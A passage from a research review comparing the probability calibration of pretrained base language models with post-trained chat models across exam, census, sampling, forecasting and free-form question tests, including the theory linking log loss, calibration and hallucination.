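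A stronger objection is to the test's procedure, because averaging over the two orders of the options can push scores towards the middle. Suppose a model's information about a person favours a high income by odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, but the model also has a bias that multiplies the odds of whichever option is labelled A by 9. It then gives "above $50,000" a probability of 97% when that option comes first and 31% when it comes second, for an average of 64%. Some of the bunching around 0.5 may therefore come from a bias towards one letter rather than from poor estimates of how predictable incomes are, though the user gets a bad probability in both cases.

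The claim that pretrained models are well calibrated could be limited to formats the model handles well. That is reasonable, but there must be a way to identify those formats without looking at the calibration error, or the claim is true by definition. Good ranking doesn't guarantee good calibration, since Llama 3 70B ranks people very well and is still badly calibrated. Lettered options don't guarantee it on census questions either, although most open base models are well calibrated with them on MMLU. A likely reason for the difference is that the web has many exam questions followed by their answers, but hardly any text that pairs a census record with the person's income.

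### What examples change

If the prompt causes the poor calibration, adding solved examples should improve it, and it does. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested base and post-trained models on predicting individual people's choices, including answers to the World Values Survey and preferences between chatbot replies. These choices are uncertain in much the same way as income, but unlike the census prompts, each prompt contained earlier choices by the same person. The table gives the average ECE over five datasets.

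| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.039 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.035 | 0.183 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.053 | 0.037 |

The base models' errors on individual datasets ranged from 0.012 to 0.084. They were lowest on the two datasets where the prompts included up to 21 and 25 earlier choices, and tended to be higher where the prompts had room for only two or three. Post-training made Gemma's and Qwen's calibration much worse, but slightly improved Llama's on four of the five datasets.

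These scores probably cover all answer options rather than just the top one. Otherwise, the post-trained Gemma's ECE should have been well above 0.24 on a dataset where it was right on only 22% of questions and nearly certain of many wrong answers. The base models' calibration errors on their top answers could be up to about three times as large as the reported scores. Even so, this is the best evidence that base models can be calibrated about outcomes nobody could know for sure, though the examples supply much of what a forecaster needs, including how often each answer occurs.

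Studies of post-trained models also suggest that their probabilities are poorly calibrated because they don't reflect how common the outcome is overall. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) extended the census method to 31 datasets on subjects such as finance, medicine and transport. Without examples, the median ECE was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. On many datasets the scores were too high for nearly everyone or too low for nearly everyone, unlike the overconfidence in the census study. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) asked a range of models about whole groups, for example whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, and compared the answer probabilities with US survey data. The probabilities matched the survey frequencies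 poorly.

### Coins, urns and random numbers

Chance processes make a cleaner test because the prompt can state the correct probabilities, so the model needs no knowledge of the world. It only has to give each outcome the next-token probability stated in the prompt, and base models are surprisingly bad at this.

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave several open models prompts stating how often a coin lands on heads, then measured the probability the models assigned to heads on the next flip. The base models assigned roughly 60–80% whatever the stated rate. The instruction-tuned versions did slightly better, and larger Pythia models did no better than small ones. Example flips worked much better than stating the rate. Three were enough for a clear improvement, but even a hundred did not remove the error completely.

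In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models 200 times to draw one outcome from a stated distribution. They measured how far the results were from the target using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. This distance ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Across five target distributions, the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B averaged 0.19 to 0.20, while their post-trained versions averaged 0.34 to 0.54. In OLMo 2, the distance grew at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.44 at the end.

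Little of the base models' advantage comes from following the instruction. One target gave five options probabilities of 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%. A model that ignored these numbers and picked evenly among the options would have a distance of 0.30. The three base models did no better, with distances of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.36. They did much better on a 70/30 split between two options (0.03 to 0.15), but that target is easy to match if base models already tend to give one option about 70%, as Gupta and colleagues found with coins.

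Base models only approximate the target distribution even when it is uniform. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had several versions of Llama 3.1 each generate 1,500 random whole numbers from 0 to 10. The base versions were far closer to uniform than the post-trained ones, which strongly favoured 7. But 7 was also the most common number for the base versions, and the 70-billion-parameter base model was further from uniform than the 8-billion-parameter one.

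Sorensen and colleagues found the same mixed results when models predicted draws from an urn, this time with no examples in the prompt. The base versions of Gemma and Qwen came closer to the true probabilities than their post-trained versions did, but Llama's post-trained version came closer than its base version.

### Forecasts of future events

Forecasting questions would be the most useful test, but recent forecasting studies provide little evidence about models that have only been pretrained. The word "base" can be misleading in these studies. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) uses it for Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1 before they were fine-tuned on forecasts, but both had already been post-trained. The fine-tuning lowered Phi-4's Brier score from 0.221 to 0.200. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) also uses "base model" for the model as it was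 before the study's own training. That training rewarded accurate probabilities and lowered both the Brier score and the ECE on 965 new questions.

Chat models' forecasts are mediocre, so base models wouldn't have to be very good to beat them. GPT-4 was overconfident on 5,000 questions from the prediction market Manifold in 2023. Events it gave a 20% chance happened 35–40% of the time. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four Claude models on market questions that resolved after their training data ended. Their Brier scores were between 0.183 and 0.192, only 0.024 to 0.033 better than always forecasting the overall frequency. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Qwen3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 all had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of 50%, until training on accurate probabilities improved Qwen3's.

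A commenter on *Are language models good at making predictions* described a fairer way to test a base model's forecasts. A probability that the model writes down may be no better than the estimates of the people who wrote its training text. The researcher could instead describe the situation as the start of a story, sample many continuations, and count how often the event happens in them. This method would still fail if writers prefer some endings to others.

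## Free-form answers and the argument from the training loss

People usually ask language models questions without listing options. The main evidence that base models are calibrated on such questions comes from Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple, who tested nearly thirty such models. They also proposed an explanation of why learning to predict text should make a model calibrated about the meaning of its answers.

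### Confidence from repeated answers

Nakkiran and colleagues have a model answer each question many times, then group the answers that mean the same thing. The largest group counts as the model's answer, and its share of all the answers is the model's confidence. If $p(z\mid x)$ is the probability that the model replies to question $x$ with the string $z$, this share estimates

$$\max_k \sum_{z\,\in\,\text{group }k} p(z\mid x).$$

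Suppose a model answers "What is the longest river in France?" ten times.

| Meaning | What the model wrote | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Loire | "Loire" (3), "The Loire" (2), "It's the Loire" (1) | 6 |
| The Seine | "The Seine" (2), "Seine" (1) | 3 |
| The Rhône | "The Rhône" (1) | 1 |

The model's answer is the Loire, which is correct, and its confidence is 0.6. The most common wording appears in only three of the ten answers, so counting exact strings would have given a confidence of 0.3. To check whether 0.6 was a good estimate, we need to collect all the questions with a confidence near 0.6 and see whether the most common answer is right on about 60% of them.

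Ten answers are too few for a careful test. If a model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, the more frequent one will make up 62% of ten samples on average, because one answer usually comes out ahead by luck. With 50 samples, the average is 56%. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) prove that this upward bias disappears as the number of samples grows. They also propose choosing the answer from one batch of samples and measuring its share in another. Nakkiran and colleagues took 50 samples per question, but Tian and colleagues took only ten from their chat models, so some of the overconfidence Tian and colleagues measured may come from this bias.

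The temperature matters too, because samples follow the model's own probabilities only at a temperature of 1. If a model gives two one-word answers probabilities of 70% and 30%, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the ratio between them, so the first answer makes up 84% of the samples. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* that choosing a fixed temperature by rule of thumb gives systematically miscalibrated confidences. Nakkiran and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which is the right choice for testing what pretraining produces.

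### Base models that answer immediately

The base models came from the Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families and had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Nakkiran and colleagues tested them, along with many chat models, on four datasets:

- TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.
- SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that its creators selected to be hard for OpenAI's models.
- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.
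- OpenMathInstruct-2, a set of mostly competition-level mathematics problems.

They used up to 10,000 questions from each dataset and put five solved examples from the same dataset in every prompt. The examples showed the model whether to reply with a word or phrase, a full sentence, or (in mathematics only) written reasoning followed by the answer. A chat model, Qwen3-14B, extracted the answers from full sentences and grouped the answers to factual questions.

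They measured calibration with SmoothECE, but fixed the width of its averaging window at 0.05 to make the results comparable with an ordinary ECE. The diagrams show how the confidences are distributed but have no error bars. If 10,000 confidences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, chance adds a little less than 0.01 to SmoothECE at that window width.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on all four datasets when they answered immediately, whether in a word or in a sentence. On OpenMathInstruct, the base versions of Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors between 0.017 and 0.031. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, and calibration error did not visibly correlate with accuracy. In the multiple-choice results of Anthropic and of Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, larger models were better calibrated.

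These are the best results for base models outside multiple choice, but two features of the test made it easier. The solved examples came from the same dataset as the question, so they showed the model what kind of question to expect and what a good answer looks like. Two of the datasets are also so hard that the models probably had low confidence on most questions. Few models can solve a competition problem without writing out the steps, so low calibration error on these datasets mainly shows that a model's answers vary when it can't find the right one. This is still useful to know, because a model could instead give the same wrong answer 50 times.

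### Chat models

Many of the chat models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. For some of the most extreme results, however, the format of the replies is a more likely cause than the models' confidence. With one of the two styles that leave out reasoning, all six Qwen3 chat models had calibration errors between 0.88 and 0.96 on OpenMathInstruct. A model can have an error of 0.95 only if it gives the same answer to a question almost every time and is almost never right. Nakkiran and colleagues report that models, especially Qwen models, sometimes wrote out their reasoning when the prompt asked for a single word. They also discarded short-answer replies to mathematics problems if these were too long.

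Nakkiran and colleagues also made a cleaner comparison between three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on instructions, and a version that then went through preference training (DPO). The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The ICLR abstract of their paper attributes miscalibration to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general, but the Mistral comparison suggests that preference training in particular is responsible, as their theory would predict.

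### Base models that reason first

Base models were clearly miscalibrated when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. On both mathematics datasets, they became underconfident. The three Qwen3 base models that had calibration errors of 0.03 or less without reasoning had errors of 0.20 to 0.23 with it. Their chat versions had errors of 0.10 to 0.15 with reasoning.

The underconfidence arises because the method takes the share of solutions that reach the most common answer as its confidence in that answer. Suppose 60% of a model's solutions to each problem reach the right answer and the rest go wrong in many different ways. The right answer will almost always be the most common, so the model is right nearly 100% of the time, but its confidence is only 0.6. That figure is accurate for the chance that any one solution is right, but too low for the chance that the most common answer is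 right, which is what the test measures.

At least one model was poorly calibrated when it answered without reasoning. This was the smallest Qwen2.5 base model, with 0.5 billion parameters, when it had to reply to GSM8K questions in full sentences.

### Why a low loss should mean good calibration

Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, also known as the log loss. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability $q$ on a set of questions, and the answer is right on 60% of them. If we count only whether the answer is right, its average loss is

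$$L(q)=-0.6\log q-0.4\log(1-q).$$

The slope of $L$ is zero when $0.6/q=0.4/(1-q)$, so the loss is lowest at $q=0.6$, the true frequency. A model that assigns a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.696, and correcting that to 0.6 lowers the loss to 0.673. Statisticians call a loss proper if the true probability always minimises it.

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that training a model on a proper loss does not guarantee calibration. In the paper's counterexample, a model has to use a single number $x$ to tell two classes apart. Members of the first class are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and members of the second between −1 and 3. The true chance of the second class is 0 below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. Logistic regression can't match these jumps. Its lowest-loss curve is S-shaped and passes through 50%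 at only one point, so it is badly calibrated. A flat line at 50% is perfectly calibrated but has a higher loss.

Logistic regression fails here because its predictions have to follow an S-shaped curve. Replacing every prediction of 60% with 50%, for example, would lower the loss, but the resulting curve would no longer be S-shaped. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no rule of this kind lowers its loss. The loss on outcomes that the model gives a probability $v$ is lowest when $v$ equals the frequency with which they occur, so changing $v$ can lower the loss only when the two differ, which is when the model is miscalibrated.

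They also prove a version for models that are only close to calibrated. It uses the squared loss and covers only rules that change the probabilities gradually. If no such rule can lower the loss by more than 0.0004, a smoothed measure of calibration error is at most 0.02, the square root of 0.0004.

A neural network, unlike logistic regression, could apply such a rule with a few extra layers. If the rule would lower the loss, the network should learn it with further training, so a well-trained network should have no such easy improvements left. This last step is an informal argument rather than a theorem.

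The argument concerns the loss on new data, while training lowers the loss on the training data. Błasiok and colleagues think this difference explains why earlier image classifiers, such as those that Guo and colleagues tested, were overconfident. Developers trained them to fit small datasets almost perfectly, after which the two losses were only weakly related. Language models are usually trained on so much text that the two losses stay close.

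### From tokens to meanings

A language model outputs probabilities for tokens, not for groups of answers with the same meaning. To lower its confidence in the answer "the Loire" from 0.7 to 0.6, it would have to make every wording of that answer less probable, starting with the first token.

Nakkiran and colleagues work out how. Let $g$ be the probability that the model's finished answer will fall in the top group, given the words so far and a candidate next token. The corrected model multiplies the probability of that token by

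$$1+(r-1)\,g$$

and then rescales the probabilities of all the tokens to sum to 1. The constant $r$ sets the size of the correction. Odds of 0.7 to 0.3 have to become odds of 0.6 to 0.4, so $r=(0.6/0.4)/(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.64$. If the next token is "Loire", the answer is certain to be in the top group and the factor is 0.64. If it is "Seine", $g$ is 0 and the factor is 1. If it is "The", which could lead to any of the rivers, $g$ might still be 0.7, and the factor is 0.75.

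The correction is therefore simple as long as the network can estimate $g$, which before the first token is the model's confidence in its top answer. To estimate it, the network has to predict which answers it is likely to give, not which answer is correct. This should be easy for "What is the longest river in France?" For a long mathematics problem, the model would have to predict the result of its reasoning before it starts. This should be hard, because a model that could do it reliably would have little need for the reasoning. The theory predicts good calibration for immediate answers and allows poor calibration after reasoning, which matches the experimental results.

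The argument covers supervised fine-tuning as well as pretraining, but not DPO or reinforcement learning, which don't minimise log loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no correction of this kind lowers its loss. They also prove that a small circuit can compute the correction from $g$. But they explicitly assume, rather than prove, that training finds every correction that is easy to compute. They acknowledge that earlier researchers made versions of all three predictions (that base models are calibrated, and that reinforcement learning and reasoning can spoil this). The agreement with experiment is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than it would be if the theory had come first.

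### Is the correction easy to learn?

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the condition about predictable answers directly. For each of five sizes of Qwen2.5 base model, they trained a small add-on (a LoRA adapter) to read a GSM8K question and immediately predict the distribution of the model's own final answers. Training the adapter doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so in principle a researcher could use the method to predict whether a model will be calibrated on questions that nobody has solved.

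Where the add-ons predicted the answers well, the models were well calibrated. The add-ons did badly when models wrote out their reasoning and when the smallest model answered in full sentences, and calibration was also poor in those cases. This supports the theory, but there are only 15 data points, and much of the pattern is the difference between answering with and without reasoning, so anything else that reasoning changes could produce a similar pattern. The smallest model is the more convincing case because it shows the same link without reasoning.

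Zucchet and Linderman found that a base model's average entropy matches its loss when every prediction follows text written by people. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested whether this still holds when the model continues from its own output. They gave base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama and Pythia families the first 128 tokens of Wikipedia passages, stories or programs, and let them write up to about a thousand more. The entropy started close to the loss on human text but rose steadily as the models wrote, which means they became less certain about what came next. The loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already reported this rise in entropy in GPT-2 and an older type of network.

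Larger models hardly improved on this for ordinary text. The error scaled roughly as model size to the power −0.05, so a model 100 times as large would have an error only about 20% smaller. On code, the power was about −0.3, so the same increase in size would make the error about three quarters smaller.

Cao and colleagues attribute the drift to accumulated small mistakes. In training, a model always continues human text, so it gets little training in continuing after a strange word of its own. They prove that adjusting each token according to the expected entropy of what follows could remove the drift without raising the loss, if one could predict that entropy. As in the reasoning experiments, the correction exists but requires a difficult forecast of the model's own future output. Short answers may be well calibrated partly because they end before many mistakes can accumulate.

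### How much the test questions matter to the training loss

The other condition is that the test questions resemble the training text. Even if they do, such questions may contribute very little to the training loss. In the example above, correcting 0.7 to 0.6 lowered the loss by 0.023 per question. If one token in 100,000 is the answer to such a question, the average loss over all the text falls by 0.0000002. The argument doesn't guarantee that training will achieve so small an improvement.

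Nakkiran and colleagues handle this by assuming that the model has no easy improvements left on each test set separately. They suggest this is plausible if the network can classify the question by type, because it could then learn a correction for that type alone. The assumption seems reasonable for their datasets, since trivia and school mathematics are easy to recognise and common on the web. It is much less reasonable for the census records that Cruz and colleagues used, because the training text probably contains little like them.

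### Calibrated models that state falsehoods

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues, uses a related argument to reach a different conclusion: a calibrated base model must produce some false statements. (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a later version in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.)

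Birthdays show why. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, a model that has to name a date can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. It is then perfectly calibrated, because each date is right that often, but the date it writes will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The number of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training text can be used to estimate how many are missing. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the theory predicts that a base model will be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays.

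The form of calibration that the proof needs is much weaker than a low ECE. Let $E$ be the set of plausible false statements, and let $A$ be the set of all statements to which the model gives a probability above $1/|E|$. The miscalibration is

$$\delta=\bigl|\hat p(A)-p(A)\bigr|,$$

where $\hat p(A)$ is the share of the model's own output that falls in $A$, and $p(A)$ is the share of the training distribution that does. The rate of false statements is then at least

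$$2\,e-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta,$$

where $V$ is the set of valid statements and $e$ is the error rate of a classifier that uses the model's probabilities to separate valid statements from false ones. A model that can't tell them apart therefore has to produce errors, unless $\delta$ is large.

The reason to expect a small $\delta$ again comes from the training loss. Multiply the probability of every statement in $A$ by a constant $s$ and rescale so that the total is 1. The loss changes by

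$$-p(A)\log s+\log\bigl(1-\hat p(A)+s\,\hat p(A)\bigr),$$

and the slope of this at $s=1$ is $\hat p(A)-p(A)$. If $\delta$ isn't zero, a small change in $s$ lowers the loss, so a model that can make this change should end training with $\delta$ close to zero.

But $\delta$ compares only two totals. It is zero for a model that gives every statement the same probability, and it could also be zero for a model that is badly miscalibrated on both sides of the threshold. The theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, requires a stricter form of calibration. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), by Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, restates the requirement as follows. Among statements that the model gives the same probability, that probability has to match the average true probability.

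Neither theorem is evidence that base models are calibrated in the sense that matters to someone asking a question. The only calibration measurements in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* are OpenAI's two GPT-4 diagrams, which cover only the answer letters A to D on exam questions and don't measure $\delta$. In a talk of the same title, Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical".

Simulations support the link between calibration and false statements. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the rate of false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, worsened the model's calibration and in some cases halved the rate of false statements.

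A calibrated model that makes things up can still be useful if we sample it more than once. Fifty made-up birthdays will mostly differ from one another, so the method of Nakkiran and colleagues would assign very low confidence to the most common one.

### Calibrated to text or to the truth

Even if the argument works, it shows only that a base model is calibrated to text like its training data. That makes the model calibrated to the truth only if questions in such text are normally followed by correct answers.

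A popular answer to the question "How much of the brain do people use?" is 10%, but this is a myth, and people use nearly all of it. Suppose that 60% of the answers to this question in the training text repeat the myth and 40% correct it. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the myth a probability of 0.6, and the myth will be the largest group among its answers. Now suppose we score the model in two ways on a hundred questions with equally popular myths.

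| What counts as right | Confidence in the top answer | Share right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer that the text gives | 0.60 | 60% | 0 |
| The true answer | 0.60 | 0% | 0.60 |

More training on the same text would not help, because moving 90% of the model's probability to the true answers would raise its loss on these questions from 0.67 to 1.42.

The theory of hallucination avoids this problem by assuming that the training text contains no errors. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework behind the 2023 theorem counts anything the source documents can contain as a fact and has no separate notion of truth, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only if it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* treats errors copied from the training text as an additional problem, and notes that post-training reduces some of them,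 including common misconceptions. Post-training can therefore bring a model's answers closer to the truth while moving its probabilities away from the training text.

For most trivia questions, the difference between the answers in the training text and the correct answers is small. If myths like these made up 2% of a dataset, they would add only about 0.01 to the calibration error. The difference is largest on TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen because people tend to get them wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models to be miscalibrated on it, but they didn't test this. With lettered options, the base versions of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B did have much larger calibration errors on TruthfulQA than on MMLU, though Anthropic's largest base model was well calibrated on both.

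Nakkiran and colleagues say that a poor result on TruthfulQA would be consistent with their theory, because its questions don't resemble the training text in the way the theory requires. That is fair, since we can say in advance why the text and the truth differ on those questions. But if researchers can wait until they see a bad result to decide that a dataset is too unlike the training text, no result could count against the theory. Their LoRA experiment doesn't solve this problem, because it tests whether a model can predict its own answers, not whether those answers follow the question in real text.

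The prompt also affects what kind of text the model is predicting. The myth might follow the brain question 60% of the time on web forums but only 5% of the time in the answer key of a science quiz. A prompt with five correctly answered questions looks much more like the answer key, so a base model that predicts text well should give the myth a lower probability. If so, the solved examples in the experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues showed the models how to format their replies and also made the true answer a better prediction of what comes next. A user who asks a question without examples wouldn't get that second benefit.

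## Where the studies agree and why their numbers differ

Calibration errors published for base models since 2022 range from 0.004 to 0.52. The table lists the main studies ("B" means billion parameters).

| Study and base models | Weights | Task | Answer format | Examples in prompt | Scoring | Questions | Error bars | Base ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues: Anthropic, up to 52B | Closed | MMLU, BIG-bench, others | Letters | 0 or 5 | Top answer | About 14,000 on MMLU | No | Charts only |
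| OpenAI: GPT-4 | Closed | Part of MMLU | Letters | Not stated | Probably all options | Not stated | No | 0.007 |
| Zhu and colleagues: Pythia, up to 12B | Open | Ordinary text | Next token | None | Top token | 100,000 | No | Below 0.1 |
| *Mind the Gap*: eleven models | Open | MMLU | Letters | 0 | Probably all options | 14,042 | Range over option orders, one model | Below 0.012 for seven models |
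| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues: six models, 4B–70B | Open | MMLU | Letters | 0 | Probably top answer | Probably 285 | No | 0.040–0.103 |
| Same six models | Open | MMLU | P(True) | 0 | All options | Probably 285 | No | 0.021–0.191 |
| Same six models | Open | MMLU | Written percentage | 0 | All options | Probably 285 | No | 0.173–0.521 |
| Luo and colleagues: three models, 7B–12B | Open | MedMCQA | Letters | 0 | Top answer | 70% of a fixed pool | Spread over five splits | 0.044–0.095 |
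| Cruz and colleagues: eight models, 2B–141B | Open | Census income | Two letters | 0 | Probability of the outcome | 160,000 | No | 0.14–0.25 |
| Same eight models | Open | Census income | Written number | 0 | Probability of the outcome | 160,000 | No | 0.07–0.37 |
| Nakkiran and colleagues: three Qwen3 models, 4B–14B | Open | Competition mathematics | Free answer, no reasoning | 5 | Most common answer | Up to 10,000 | No | 0.017–0.031 |
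| Same three models | Open | Two mathematics datasets | Free answer after reasoning | 5 | Most common answer | Up to 10,000 each | No | 0.20–0.23 |

### What repeats and what does not

In almost every comparison, the base model is better calibrated on lettered questions than its chat version. This held for GPT-4, for all six pairs that Sanz-Guerrero et al. tested, and for six of the eight pairs tested on census income. He et al. found the same for every chat model they tested. They also found that as models grew, the accuracy gap between base and chat versions shrank or even reversed, but the calibration gap remained. So the base models' better calibration isn't just a side effect of their lower accuracy.

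In some cases, though, the tuned model was better calibrated than its base version. This was true of the chat versions of Yi 34B and Mixtral 8x7B on census income, and of Llama 3.1 70B's on several benchmarks. One of Zhu and colleagues' tuned LLaMA models was also better calibrated than its base model on MMLU after one pass through the tuning data.

Two features of the evidence probably make the difference look larger than it is. First, option-letter probabilities suit a model that continues text, but chat models tend to open with a word such as "Certainly" or "Sure", as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues note, so the first token may be a poor place to look for a chat model's confidence. Second, some studies deliberately test poorly calibrated models. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) presents a repair method and tests it on four models chosen for their notably poor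 calibration. The researchers left out Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was decent. Jin and colleagues later used the same four models. Choosing such models is reasonable for testing a repair, but a reader who averages over these papers will overestimate how badly calibrated a typical chat model is.

How well calibrated base models are varies between studies. Even with lettered options, their calibration errors range from under 0.01 to 0.25. Their advantage over chat models disappears in some other formats, such as written probabilities for census outcomes.

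### Scoring, bins and sample size

Much of the disagreement on MMLU comes from how the studies measured calibration. The calibration errors measured on answer letters agree fairly well across the GPT-4 report, *Mind the Gap* and the 2026 study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, once we allow for the scoring convention and for chance on a test of 285 questions.

The census study scores the probability of one outcome, a high income, rather than the top answer or all the options, and this can change the ECE a lot. Suppose a model gives half the people a 60% chance of a high income and the other half 40%, and the true shares are 50% and 30%. Every probability is ten points too high, so the ECE is 0.10. Scoring the top answers instead gives an ECE of zero. For the first half, the model answers "high income" with 60% confidence and is right 50% of the time. For the second half, it answers "low income"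 with 60% confidence and is right 70% of the time. Both halves fall in the same bin, where the average accuracy is 60%, the same as the confidence.

With ten equal-width bins and two options, top-answer scoring can never give a higher ECE than the other method, because it merges pairs of bins and lets opposite errors cancel. The income errors would therefore be the same or smaller under top-answer scoring, which most exam studies use. For example, Llama 3 70B's ECE on income was 0.20, but its average confidence in its top answers was only 7 points away from its accuracy.

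The 19.4% calibration error that Hendrycks and colleagues reported for GPT-3 on one MMLU subject is a root-mean-square error, so it can't be compared with the ECEs in the table. If predictions are split evenly across ten bins, with nine perfectly calibrated and the tenth off by 0.30, the ECE is 0.03 and the root-mean-square error is 0.095.

None of this explains the differences between tasks. The census sample is far too large for chance to matter, and Luo and colleagues found errors of up to 0.095 on medical questions even with top-answer scoring.

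### Format and prompt

The widest range in the table comes from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' six base models on a single exam. The models were far better calibrated with letters than with written percentages.

Part of the reason is that, with letters, the four confidences always average 25%, which is also the share of options that are correct. If researchers ask about each option separately, the total need not be 100%. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the proposed answer in the chat models' own message, the totals averaged between about 198% and 315%, depending on the method. A total of 198% means an average confidence of 49.5% per option. The ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and average accuracy, so it must be at least 0.245. At 315%, it must be at least 0.54. The base models' written percentages were mostly far too high in the same way.

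The studies also differ in how much work went into their prompts. Anthropic's researchers tried several multiple-choice formats, but they say they used the first P(True) prompt they tried. An error measured with one untuned prompt is what a user would get from that prompt, but a better prompt might improve calibration, as solved examples did for base models in several studies.

### Ability

The larger the share of questions a model answers correctly, the less overconfident it can be. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Alibaba, 2025) lists a score of 87.8% on MMLU for the largest Qwen3 base model, so its ECE would be only 0.12 even if it were fully confident in every answer. The same model gets 44% right on SuperGPQA, a harder benchmark, so it could be overconfident there by as much as 56 points. A low ECE on MMLU was therefore harder to achieve for a 2022 model than it is for a 2025 model.

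Low accuracy can also make it easy to get a low ECE, which may have happened with the larger Pythia models on MMLU. A calibration test is most informative when the model's accuracy is well above chance and well below 100%.

Ability may also explain why larger models were better calibrated in some studies of exam questions but not in other tests. Cruz and colleagues found that when models predicted income from census records, larger size did not reliably improve calibration. Calibration varied more between model families than between sizes within a family. Larger models often have more exam knowledge and familiarity with the lettered format, but neither helps much with census records.

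### Errors that cancel across subjects

A model can be perfectly calibrated on an exam as a whole even if it is miscalibrated in every subject. For example, the MMLU subjects business ethics and abstract algebra have 100 questions each, according to *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025). Suppose a model answers 50 questions in each subject with 80% confidence and the other 50 with 60%.

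| Confidence | Right in business ethics | Right in abstract algebra | Right in both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 45 of 50 (90%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| 60% | 35 of 50 (70%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The model is ten points underconfident in ethics and ten points overconfident in algebra, so its perfect overall score doesn't help someone who uses it only for algebra.

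The overall score also depends on the mix of subjects. If a test draws three algebra questions for every ethics question, the model is right on 75% of the answers it gave with 80% confidence and 55% of those it gave with 60% confidence. The ECE rises from 0 to 0.05, although the model hasn't changed. This matters for GPT-4 because OpenAI never explained which part of MMLU it used.

Cruz and colleagues describe a stricter standard that rules out such cancelling, which statisticians developed to judge whether scores are fair to different groups. Applied to exam subjects $g$, it requires

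$$\Pr(\hat Y=Y\mid \hat P=p,\;G=g)=p\quad\text{for every } p \text{ and every } g.$$

Calibration clearly differed between groups of people. In the two worst cases, the post-trained Mixtral 8x22B scored Black people 0.17 lower on average than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income, and the post-trained Yi 34B scored them 0.13 lower. Anthropic's base models were also poorly calibrated on some BIG-bench tasks, even though their overall calibration curve was good.

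The stricter standard is hard to check on MMLU because each subject has few questions. With 100 questions in ten equal bins and an accuracy near 70%, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.12, enough to hide the errors in the example. Comparing average confidence with accuracy in each subject is less noisy, because chance contributes only about 0.04. Hendrycks and colleagues judged GPT-3 this way in 2020, and it would have been useful for later studies to include a chart of this comparison beside the ECE.

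### "Base" has changed its meaning

In 2022, base models usually learned from text largely as people had written it. Developers now often add questions with answers, instructions with replies, and worked reasoning before pretraining ends, commonly in a last phase called mid-training, which uses a smaller selection of data.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, lists the ingredients. After a first stage planned at about 6 trillion tokens, the base model trains on a further 100 billion. Adding up the listed sources gives these shares of that final mix:

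- 13.9% synthetic questions and answers.
- 8.3% synthetic reasoning, including traces from other companies' reasoning models.
- 6.1% instructions with replies.

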